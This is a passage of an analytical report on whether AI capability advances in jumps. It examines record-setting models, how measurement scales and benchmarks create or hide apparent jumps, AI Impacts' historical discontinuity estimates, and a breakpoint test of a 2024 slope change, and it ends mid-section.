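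According to Yin and Wang, the share of radical resets cancels out of the model's main predictions, which hold for any non-zero share of incremental attempts, including 100%. We therefore can't use the three patterns to infer how common radical resets are, or whether there were any. The model also produces bursts of records under rules that never change, so if the model is right, bursts do not require special periods in which innovation works differently.

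### Steady progress on unequal tasks

Yin and Wang acknowledge that independent draws from a fixed distribution already produce heavy-tailed waits between records. They therefore base their argument against simpler explanations on the number of records and the correlation between waits.

Steady drift and n/ln n growth can be hard to tell apart by counting records over a limited range. With a steady drift of 0.06b per attempt, the formula above gives about 9.1 records after 100 attempts and 61.5 after 1,000, which is also an increase by a factor of 6.7. Growth in the drift model is nearly logarithmic at first and nearly linear later, so over a limited range it falls between the two. The models differ more in longer histories: between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, the count rises by a factor of about 9.5 with this drift, compared with 7.5 for n/ln n. The AI tasks average only 27 attempts each,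 far too few to see this difference in a typical task.

The correlation between Q and W could come from pooling tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose that every attempt at a task has the same chance of setting a record, and that records come every 5 attempts on average in half the tasks and every 100 in the other half. A task that has gone 50 attempts without a record almost certainly belongs to the slow group, so its next record is probably far off. In the pooled data, tasks that have gone longer without a record therefore tend to take longer to produce the next one, even though waiting doesn't change any task's chance of a record.

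Unequal tasks can produce the heavy tail as well. If record rates vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean r, the probability of waiting more than w attempts is

1 / (1 + r × w),

instead of falling exponentially as it does for each task on its own. This corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 2, and a somewhat narrower spread of rates gives an exponent of 3. If r is one record per 20 attempts, the expected wait is 20 attempts immediately after a record and 120 when the last record is 100 attempts old. The variance in the number of records is its mean plus the square of its mean, close to the pattern that Yin and Wang report.

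A physical experiment also shows how fixed differences in rates can mimic a universal law. In *Static heterogeneity generates apparent universality in first-passage bursty dynamics*, Møller, Rahe and colleagues (2026) timed the intervals between molecules passing under the tip of a microscope. The intervals seemed to follow a power law over about two orders of magnitude. Using simulations, the researchers traced this pattern to fixed differences in how fast molecules moved at different places near the tip. The pattern held only within a limited range of times, and its exponent was about 1, so the result doesn't explain Yin and Wang's exponents.

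Yin and Wang attribute the large variation between tasks to early luck that later records amplify. But the tasks may instead have differed from the start. Yin and Wang divide waits by an average over tasks, which does not remove such differences. A correlation calculated within individual tasks would help separate the two explanations, but their main text does not report one.

A series of programming competitions provides some evidence that avoids this problem. In the later contests, the organisers hid competitors' solutions for the first two days and then disclosed them. Competitors set about 2.3 times as many records when solutions were visible as when they were hidden, over the same length of time, and the rate rose after disclosure within the same competitions. Differences between tasks cannot explain an increase within a competition. Nor can a fixed distribution, which predicts that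 records become rarer unless attempts become more frequent. The increase supports the idea that people set records by refining the best available solution.

In closed data science competitions, the current record holder's chance of setting another record stayed nearly constant, while everyone else's fell roughly as 1/n. Yin and Wang attribute the difference to the record holder's access to the best solution. But record holders are probably also more skilled, which would raise their chances even without that access.

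### Attempts are not days

Yin and Wang measure time in attempts, so they do not test whether progress is episodic in calendar time. Suppose a benchmark receives 10 submissions in its first year, the number doubles every year, and the last submission of each year sets a record. The records are exactly a year apart, but the waits between them are 20, 40, 80 and then 160 attempts. Measured in attempts, this history looks like an early burst followed by longer and longer gaps between records.

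Counting attempts is a reasonable way to help separate how hard a record is to break from how many people are trying. But it can't show whether AI advances steadily from year to year.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) grouped 1,079 histories of record scores by their shape over time, using benchmark results in language processing and computer vision from Papers with Code. The largest group, with 460 histories, resembled continuous growth. Another 378 rose early and then levelled off. The smallest group, with 241, stagnated for a long time before a sharp rise. The paper still concluded that gains on benchmarks were prone to unexpected bursts. The boundaries between the groups are rough because the clustering method assigned every history to one of them.

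### Single benchmarks and general capability

Papers with Code is also incomplete. Of the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues examined, 49% had results from fewer than three dates. They estimated that the repository contained about a third of the papers that reported record scores, but based this on only 14 such papers in a sample of 365. When a record score is missing, two gains look like one larger gain, and the frontier appears to stand still for longer.

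A benchmark can also stall because models have reached its ceiling or researchers have lost interest in it. When time is measured in attempts, further submissions to a benchmark at its ceiling lengthen the stasis, even if the same models are improving rapidly elsewhere. Ott and colleagues therefore describe their analysis as mainly about benchmarking practice rather than gains in AI capability.

Bursts on single benchmarks do not necessarily mean that general capability improves in bursts. An index that combines 38 benchmarks can rise smoothly if they jump at different times, but it will jump if one new method raises most of them together. Ott and colleagues found that large gains in language processing clustered only slightly around 2018 and 2019, which suggests some common cause but not a jump across the whole field.

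Yin and Wang analyse their AI data one task at a time, so they do not use it to address this question. They suggest that their model applies to frontier AI companies, and predict that records should accumulate faster where developers share their AI models. But they tested the effects of openness and access in programming and data science competitions, not among AI developers.

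## How the choice of scale and test creates or removes a jump

The dates of records depend only on the order of the scores, but the size of each gain, and whether gains are growing, also depend on the scale of measurement. Changing the scale or test can therefore make progress appear to accelerate, or hide an acceleration, even when the models are the same.

### What survives a change of scale

Taking the logarithm of every score in a capability history, or applying any other function that preserves the scores' order, can change slopes and the relative sizes of gains. It does not change which scores are records or when they were set, so tests on the waiting times between records give the same results.

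For example, in METR's January 2026 figures, the 50% time horizon was 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Step | Days between releases | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 93 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 106 | 0.58 |

Progress per day sped up by about 18% when measured in minutes but slowed by about 27% when measured in doublings. Neither change is statistically meaningful, since METR's interval for GPT-5's time horizon alone runs from 117 to 480 minutes. But better measurements would not remove the conflict, because progress across the same three time horizons can speed up on one scale and slow down on the other.

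Shifting a scale or stretching it evenly doesn't change the ratio between an earlier and a later slope. For example, the ratio would stay the same if Epoch AI anchored the ECI to two other models. Only a rescaling that stretches some parts of the range more than others can change it.

For any single history of records, some order-preserving scale makes progress perfectly steady. If we score each record by the number of days since the first one, the records fall on a straight line. Nobody would use this scale, but because it exists, anyone who claims that progress accelerated needs a reason to prefer a different one.

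Some comparisons of speed don't depend on the choice of scale. If one company takes two years to raise its best score from 40% to 60% and another takes one year, the second company covered that range faster on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Acceleration is harder to establish because it requires comparing progress over different ranges, such as 40% to 60% and then 60% to 80%.

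### Ten correct steps in a row

Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^10. The table applies this rule to four successive models.

| Model | Accuracy per step | Ten steps in a row | A hundred steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
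| A | 80% | 10.7% | under 0.001% |
| B | 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% |
| C | 95% | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| D | 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% |

If the models came out a year apart, accuracy per step would rise by 10, 5 and then 4 points, which looks like a slowdown. Success on ten steps would rise by about 24, 25 and 31 points, which looks like a mild acceleration. Success on a hundred steps would stay near zero until model D.

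All three columns rank the models in the same order, so in principle they give the same record dates. But a real test has a limited number of questions. On a hundred questions of a hundred steps each, models A and B would almost certainly both score zero, and model C would score zero more than half the time. These ties remove records and make the eventual rise look even more sudden.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

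Researchers call an ability of a language model emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, especially if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as size increases. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring rule often creates the suddenness. On exact-match tasks, as in the table, accuracy on a whole answer of L tokens is roughly the accuracy per token (a digit or fragment of text) raised to the power L, so smooth improvement per token can produce a sudden rise in the score. They acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but found that the approximation reproduced the shape of the published curves.

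Multiple-choice scoring applies a threshold. If the probability a model gives to the correct one of two options rises from 40% to 45%, 49% and then 51%, its score on that question is 0, 0, 0 and then 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a latent score rises smoothly with scale but the benchmark measures only the probability that the score exceeds a threshold.

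Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic with four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as the models grew. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were above chance on exact accuracy, so some of the earlier scores of zero came from tests with too few questions.

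They then examined published results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often the benchmark uses those rules. For a more direct test, they took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump under multiple-choice scoring. The jumps disappeared when they rescored these tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

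Later work found jumps that remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, over the course of training. Two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, began to improve only after the training loss, a measure of error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. If performance is truly flat before that point, no order-preserving rescaling can remove the bend, because equal scores stay equal after rescaling. But when scores are noisy, a flat stretch can be hard to tell from a very slow rise.

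*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the claim that a new metric made the jumps disappear, and lists tasks such as modular arithmetic where performance remained discontinuous. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps in BIG-Bench. The score divides the range of results by the square root of the median squared change between successive models. For results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 points and the median squared change is 100, so the score is 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence despite the final rise of 70 points.

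The clearest recent evidence for real jumps concerns single skills in small models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied five sizes of the Pythia language model, with ten random starting points for each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. In the plotted training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then shot up between two saved versions of the model. The timing of the jump varied with the starting point. All the models with 160 million or more parameters learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did.

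Baherwani and colleagues traced these jumps to attention patterns, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. When they copied the patterns from just after a jump into the version of the model saved just before it, that version gained most of the improvement. This is hard to explain as an effect of scoring, because they changed the model and kept the metric the same. But the largest of these models was about 400 times smaller than GPT-3, so the result may not hold for frontier systems.

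An average over many skills can rise smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly, just as an index of many benchmarks can. The steps become visible when the average covers few skills. Baherwani and colleagues found that the overall error on an artificial task with 16 separate rules fell in steps as the model learned one rule after another.

As of 2026, the evidence supports both explanations. Scoring rules created many of the reported jumps, but some skills do appear abruptly. The dispute is about jumps that occur as models grow or train longer, so it does not tell us whether the frontier jumped in a particular year. A smooth metric isn't necessarily the right one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the choice of metric also depends on what counts as mastering the task. Partial credit for correct digits is a good way to follow learning, but an accountant needs every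 digit to be right.

### Changing the tasks or the software

When METR expanded its task suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over a year, that is the difference between about 10-fold and about 17-fold growth. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore have a slightly different underlying trend. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023, so a large part of that trend still comes from the old suite.

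*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range that the best models' horizons passed through in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours and on none of those that take two to four. Only six tasks were in the longer group, mostly cybersecurity contests, so a developer that trained heavily on such contests could have raised its model's horizon considerably.

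The post also suggests that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the S-curve that METR fits. A METR researcher replied in the comments that other curves give an exponential trend too. He thinks the trend arises because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length, and models' raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate. The trend therefore depends more on the choice of tasks than on the fitted curve.

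The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can also matter. METR switched harnesses in the same update and compared the two on its old tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was therefore 13 times as long as GPT-4o's with the old harness and 27 times with the new one. Much of this change could be noise, since the difference in scores between harnesses was statistically significant for GPT-4o but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

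Differences between harnesses also affect the data behind capability indices. Ho and colleagues note that the scores they took from outside sources generally came from different harnesses for different models, even on the same benchmark. If a model scores 50% with one harness and 95% with another, those scores are about three units apart under the formula behind the ECI, with a slope of 1. A history that switched from the first harness to the second between two equally capable models would therefore show a jump.

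### Does capability have a natural unit?

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. A thermometer has them because one more degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. A model with a higher score is probably more capable, but equal gains in score need not be equal gains in capability.

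Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis doubts that minutes measure capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so in minutes that single upgrade was a larger advance than all earlier progress. A logarithmic scale avoids this conclusion, and Lewis thinks it better reflects how human working time grows with difficulty. It also makes the trend less sensitive to which people were timed on the tasks. If a slower group took twice as long on every task, all the horizons would double and the doubling time would stay the same, but if they were slower only on the long tasks, the trend would become steeper.

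The ECI's intervals come from the S-curve that converts benchmark scores into capability. On the standard curve with a slope of 1, rising from 50% to 73% counts as much as rising from 88% to 95%. On a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the first gain counts more than three times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, and they fit the benchmark data about equally well (R² of 0.864 for the S-curve and 0.868 for the straight line), so the data give little reason to prefer one set of intervals. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because changing the curve affects small gaps between models more than the overall trend.

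Lewis is more worried about changes in the benchmarks. Suppose models steadily gain 2 points a year in factual knowledge and 6 in reasoning. An index that weights the two equally rises by 4 points a year. If new benchmarks then shift all the weight to reasoning, the index rises by 6 points a year, although progress has not accelerated in either skill. Lewis suggests that something similar may have happened in 2024, when many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. He estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models of similar capability about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones.

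METR's suite could have produced a similar bend. It joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and a long task resembles a chain of short steps. As in the ten-step example, a small improvement on each step can produce a large improvement on the whole task. Lewis observes that models' total scores began to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where the short tasks run out. Fitting one curve to both sets can also have odd effects. For example, changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%.

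Two measures built in different ways agree. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability scores and log time horizons on about 60% of the models that had both, and used the rest for validation. They report an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 when they used single benchmarks to predict the horizon. This is good evidence that both measures track something in common, so neither is likely to be mostly noise.

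But two measures can correlate this highly and still disagree about whether progress accelerated. Of the invented histories at the start of this report, the steady one gained 3 points every year, while the slope-change one went from 2 points a year to 4. The R² between them is 0.97 because both rise throughout. Lewis similarly observes that the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with models' ranks, which don't show how far apart the models are.

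A correlation also cannot rule out a shared artefact. If reasoning tasks stretched the upper part of both scales, the two measures would bend together and correlate closely. Testing this would require a measure that the change in tasks did not affect. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the WeirdML benchmark, which fits Lewis's explanation, but one benchmark is weak evidence.

Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be sharper, in which case the formula corrects for this as intended. Or the older benchmarks may look less sharp only because most models tested on them score near the ceiling. Ho and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the choice of benchmarks by dropping random subsets, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of fits. That supports the average slope, but any general shift towards reasoning would remain after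 dropping benchmarks at random. Refitting the index on only the earlier or only the later benchmarks would be a better test, but Lewis did not try it because, with so little data left, a real change in slope could disappear too.

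## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

A gain of 6 points on the ECI and a gain of 60 degrees in a superconductor's working temperature have no common unit, but we can compare how long each would have taken at its earlier pace. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses this measure to study how often technologies jump ahead of their trends. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) treats the frequency of such jumps in other technologies as a baseline for what to expect from AI.

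### From a gain to a number of years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation, which comes down to four steps.

1. Choose a metric, such as the height of the tallest building, and collect its past values and their dates.
2. Decide whether the earlier trend is linear or exponential, and when it began.
3. Compute the past rate, which is the average progress per year between the first and last points of that trend. The new point doesn't count towards it.
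4. Divide the new gain by the past rate and subtract the time since the last point:

jump in years = gain / past rate − years since the last point.

Suppose a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate, and 5 years have passed, so the invention is 95 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 10 years "substantial" and one of at least 100 years "large". If the trend is exponential, the same calculation uses the logarithm of the metric.

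Measuring a jump in years removes some of the dependence on scale, because the units cancel. Even taking a logarithm doesn't change the result if the analyst changes the assumed curve to match. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) describes reactions to a graph in which chess programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for decades. Some readers objected that linear gains in rating were really exponential gains in quality. In that case, an exponential trend in quality would be equivalent to a linear trend in ratings, and every jump would be the same size in years on either scale. The size can change if the analyst transforms the data, for example by taking a logarithm, but still assumes a straight line.

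Subtracting the elapsed time also means that the method detects only advances that put a technology ahead of its earlier trend. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, AI Impacts counts no jump.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 technological trends (the project's main page counts 38). In ten events, at least one metric clearly jumped by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate.

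| Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
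| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

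Another five events were clearly 10 to 100 years ahead. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead by the formula, but Grace did not consider them robust, meaning that the earlier trend was too noisy, short or irregular for the departure to be surprising. She used her own judgement to decide this, and required a larger jump when the trend was more ambiguous. About three-quarters of the events that passed the ten-year threshold were not robust.

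The result can also depend on the assumed curve. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and Grace compared it with the trend for the Royal Navy's largest warships. The ship was about 400 years ahead if that trend was linear or exponential. But the growth of warships had been more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity as it nears a fixed date, here the late 1860s. On that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

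### Image recognition, chess and Go

Two of the trends concern AI directly, and neither contains a jump of ten years. One is the error rate in ImageNet, an annual image-labelling competition that began in 2010. Its 2012 winner, a neural network called AlexNet, is often credited with starting the deep learning boom. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet 3, 4 or 6 years ahead of trend, depending on the scale.

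The best error rates were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% for AlexNet. These figures can also be used to calculate the error rate AlexNet would have needed to be ten years ahead.

| Scale | AlexNet's jump, years | Error needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 | below zero |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 | 9.7% |
| 1 / error rate | 6 | 13.3% |

On the plain error rate, even a program that made no mistakes would have been only 9.75 years ahead, so the test could not have found a substantial jump. AI Impacts considers the other two scales more plausible, because it expects cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% to be harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. Another AI Impacts page, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, gives AlexNet's error as 15.3%, which would raise the three jumps to about 3, 5 and 7 years.

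The bigger weakness is that the past rate of progress comes from a single year. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been 10.5 years ahead of the trend on the logarithmic scale. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of such a short trend is "entirely ambiguous".

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays chess programs against each other and publishes Elo ratings, which estimate strength from the results of games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. The trend was so regular that a four-year jump in 2008 stood out. Part of that jump came from hardware, because the association moved some programs to a faster computer at about the time a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 Elo points, which gives an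 expected score of about two-thirds against the earlier average program. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped, but by roughly 120 points less.

AI Impacts' earlier analysis, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, dates what appears to be the same jump to 2007 and estimates its size at a little over five years of earlier progress. Both estimates are well below ten years. But we cannot use the ratings to assess AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Some readers of the Princeton post complained that its graph left AlphaZero out. AI Impacts has heard the claim that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability of one system to play several games, but has not investigated it. It would also want to know whether anyone had tried to improve that ability before AlphaZero.

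AI Impacts gives no jump in years for Go. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimated that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level, which they had passed by 1987, to superhuman level in 2017. Early programs rarely played in tournaments, so estimates of their strength are partly guesswork. The data behind computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* have other problems. They come from games against people rated under different national systems, and the hardware ranges from two-core laptops in November 2014 to the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips that DeepMind's AlphaGo used in October 2015.

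AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in that match. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage called this perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule" by reported performance. But in 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Progress slowed after that prediction, so AlphaGo looks early compared with the trend just before it, but roughly on time compared with the trend as of 2011.

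Brundage also questions whether earlier programs are a fair baseline. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one of its main rivals, at Facebook, had one or two. With 48 processors and a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, and more hardware took it from about 2,200 Elo to well over 3,000. A large part of the jump therefore came from higher spending. This matters for forecasting because a company can raise its spending suddenly only while it has money to spare.

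### o1-preview on the ECI

The same calculation works for the ECI. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, scored 135.9 in September 2024. The previous record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0 in June, so the gain was 5.9 points in 84 days, or 0.23 years. Before that, the record had risen from GPT-4's 125.8 to 130.0 in 464 days, or 3.3 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 5.9 points would take 1.8 years. Subtracting the 0.23 years that actually passed leaves a jump of about 1.6 years.

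| Basis for the past rate | Points per year | Jump, years |
|---|---|---|
| Records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI's longer-run rate before April 2024 | about 8 | 0.5 |
| Records from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3 | 0.3 |

The same scores give a jump five times as large with the slowest rate as with the fastest. AI Impacts' rules don't specify which rate to use. GPT-4's long lead ended with four records in less than four months. AI Impacts generally starts a new trend when progress seems to have entered a faster phase, so an analyst could reasonably start one from Claude 3 Opus. Another could treat those months as noise around a slower trend. The longer-run rate uses scores going back to December 2021, and Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

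The size of a jump depends on errors in old scores as well as new ones. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 is 12 points wide. If GPT-4's true score were 3 points lower, the jump in the first row of the table would be 0.8 years, and if it were 3 points higher, the jump would be 6 years. Uncertainty about the new models' scores has a smaller effect. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, which came out with o1-preview, 136.64 points with a 90% interval from 132.97 to 138.02. At 3.3 points a year, the ends of that interval correspond to jumps of 0.7 and 2.2 years.

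All of these jumps fall short of ten years, but that threshold is far too high for a field that moves this fast. At 8 points a year, a model would have to gain more than 80 points at once to be ten years ahead. The whole rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 was about 35 points. Even a single release that made two years of progress would not fall into any of AI Impacts' categories.

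### Large jumps from steady progress

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress but does not compare them with a null model. Its figures therefore come without p-values and do not show how often steady progress with noise would produce jumps of the same size.

Under the earlier null model, in which yearly gains average 3 points, a gain of 8 points is 8/3 − 1 = 1.7 years ahead of trend, close to the largest figure in the table for o1-preview. The gain is 1.7 years ahead whether earlier progress was smooth or noisy, but it is much less surprising if that progress was noisy.

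This calculation assumes that the analyst knows the true rate. AI Impacts requires only two earlier points, so the past rate may come from a single earlier gain, as it does for AlexNet. If that gain is small, the next one will look large by comparison. If gains have a standard deviation of 2 points and the earlier gain is positive, about 13% of steady histories would show a jump of 1.7 years or more, and about 2% would show a jump of ten years or more. A ten-year jump measured against the true rate would need a gain of 33 points, 15 standard deviations above the average.

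Missing data can make a jump look larger than it was. Whitney's famous cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead. AI Impacts thinks gaps in its knowledge of early gins could easily explain both results. When sources show only that a metric improved between two dates, AI Impacts assigns the whole improvement to the later date, which can merge several small steps into one big one.

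AI Impacts deals with these problems by excluding points where it suspects that earlier data are missing, and by judging whether a jump is robust. This judgement takes the place of a significance test. Nuclear weapons need no test, because no plausible noise in the history of explosives could produce a factor of more than a thousand. But the judgement is much less reliable for a jump of a few years on a short trend. Nobody has measured how often a researcher would call a jump robust in an artificial history with no jump.

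### Cases chosen for their jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from personal contacts, questions on Facebook and Quora, and image searches for steep graphs. It also offered a bounty of $50 to $500 per strong example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. At the end of 2019, AI Impacts had yet to fully investigate around fifty suggestions.

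This selection makes jumps look more common than they are. AI Impacts acknowledges this and describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump, and each trend averaged about one such jump per thousand years. The selection therefore undermines any claim that a third of all technologies jump ahead by a century, but it strengthens the claim that such jumps are rare in any given year. The bound is not strict, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

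Whether a jump appears also depends on the metric an analyst chooses. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead in explosive power per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts tries to avoid metrics that someone could construct just to contain a jump, and gives weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street as a deliberately silly example. Grace also prefers to count events instead of jumps, because one event can cause jumps in many similar metrics.

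Jumps were especially common in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as a ship's size or a gun's firing rate, which are useful but not the whole point of the product. Product features averaged 4.6 substantial jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other metrics. If AI follows the same pattern, we should expect more jumps on benchmarks for narrow skills than on an index of general capability. AI Impacts also excludes the first appearance of an ability, because any progress from zero is infinitely far ahead of a flat trend and the method can't measure it.

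The absence of large jumps in chess and image recognition is very weak evidence about AI. The two trends together cover about 36 years, so at a rate of one large, robust jump per thousand years, the expected number of jumps is 0.036. Even if AI were ten times as prone to jumps as the other technologies, there would be about a 70% chance of finding none.

### Jumps and faster growth

Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 is a clear case. The highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before its discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If the link is real, a jump is a sign that further fast progress is likely. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

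The method itself creates part of the link. When a trend becomes steeper, the first point on the new slope lies above the old trend line, so the formula gives a jump even if no single advance was exceptional. The invented slope-change history, which gains 2 points a year for three years and then 4, produces jumps of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 years in its last three years. The level-jump history produces one jump of 3 years, followed by a year that falls half a year behind the updated trend. The next few scores therefore make the two patterns easier to tell apart. On the ECI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models and has not returned to its old pace.

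## Testing for a change of slope in 2024

If the slope of the ECI frontier has changed permanently, two straight lines should fit its history better than one. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, and METR's time horizons also began growing faster that year. But almost any irregular series appears to change slope somewhere, so a test has to account for how the analyst found the change.

### Two lines joined at a breakpoint

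The usual tool is segmented regression, which fits two lines that meet at the breakpoint c:

score at time t = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − c) + noise.

The last term is zero before c, so the slope changes from b to b + d at c. Steady progress means d = 0. In the invented slope-change history near the start of this report, a = 10, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 2.

For any given c, least squares finds the values of a, b and d that minimise the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total squared distance between the scores and the fitted lines. If c is unknown, the analyst tries many dates and keeps the one with the smallest RSS. Epoch AI did this for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set records. It tried 5,000 dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the records because a slope fitted to only one or two points is unreliable.

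The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 afterwards, 1.85 times as steep. Refitting the published scores gives a residual sum of squares of 236.8 for a single line and 138.2 for two lines joined at the breakpoint. Some reduction was certain, because adding a bend can never worsen the fit.

### The Chow test

Gregory Chow's test of 1960 compares one line through the whole history with separate lines before and after a date fixed in advance. If S is the RSS of the single line and S₁ and S₂ are those of the separate lines, the statistic is

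F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)],

where n is the number of points and k is the number of coefficients per line, here two. The numerator is the improvement per extra coefficient, and the denominator estimates the noise that remains. If progress was steady, F should be around 1.

For the 17 ECI records and a break on 8 April 2024, S₁ is 108.8 and S₂ is 26.1, so F = (101.9/2) / (134.9/13) = 4.9. If progress were steady and the break date had been fixed in advance, F would be at least this large about 2.6% of the time. Lines that meet at the break need only one extra coefficient, d, and the same calculation gives F = 10.0 and a p-value of 0.7%.

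Both calculations assume equal noise before and after the break, but the variance around the early line is about 27, compared with 3 around the later line, probably because few benchmarks cover the oldest models. A test that compares the two slopes while allowing for unequal noise gives a p-value of about 5%.

The larger problem is that Epoch AI chose April 2024 because it gave the best fit. An analyst could use these p-values if they had named that date before seeing the scores.

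### Allowing for the search

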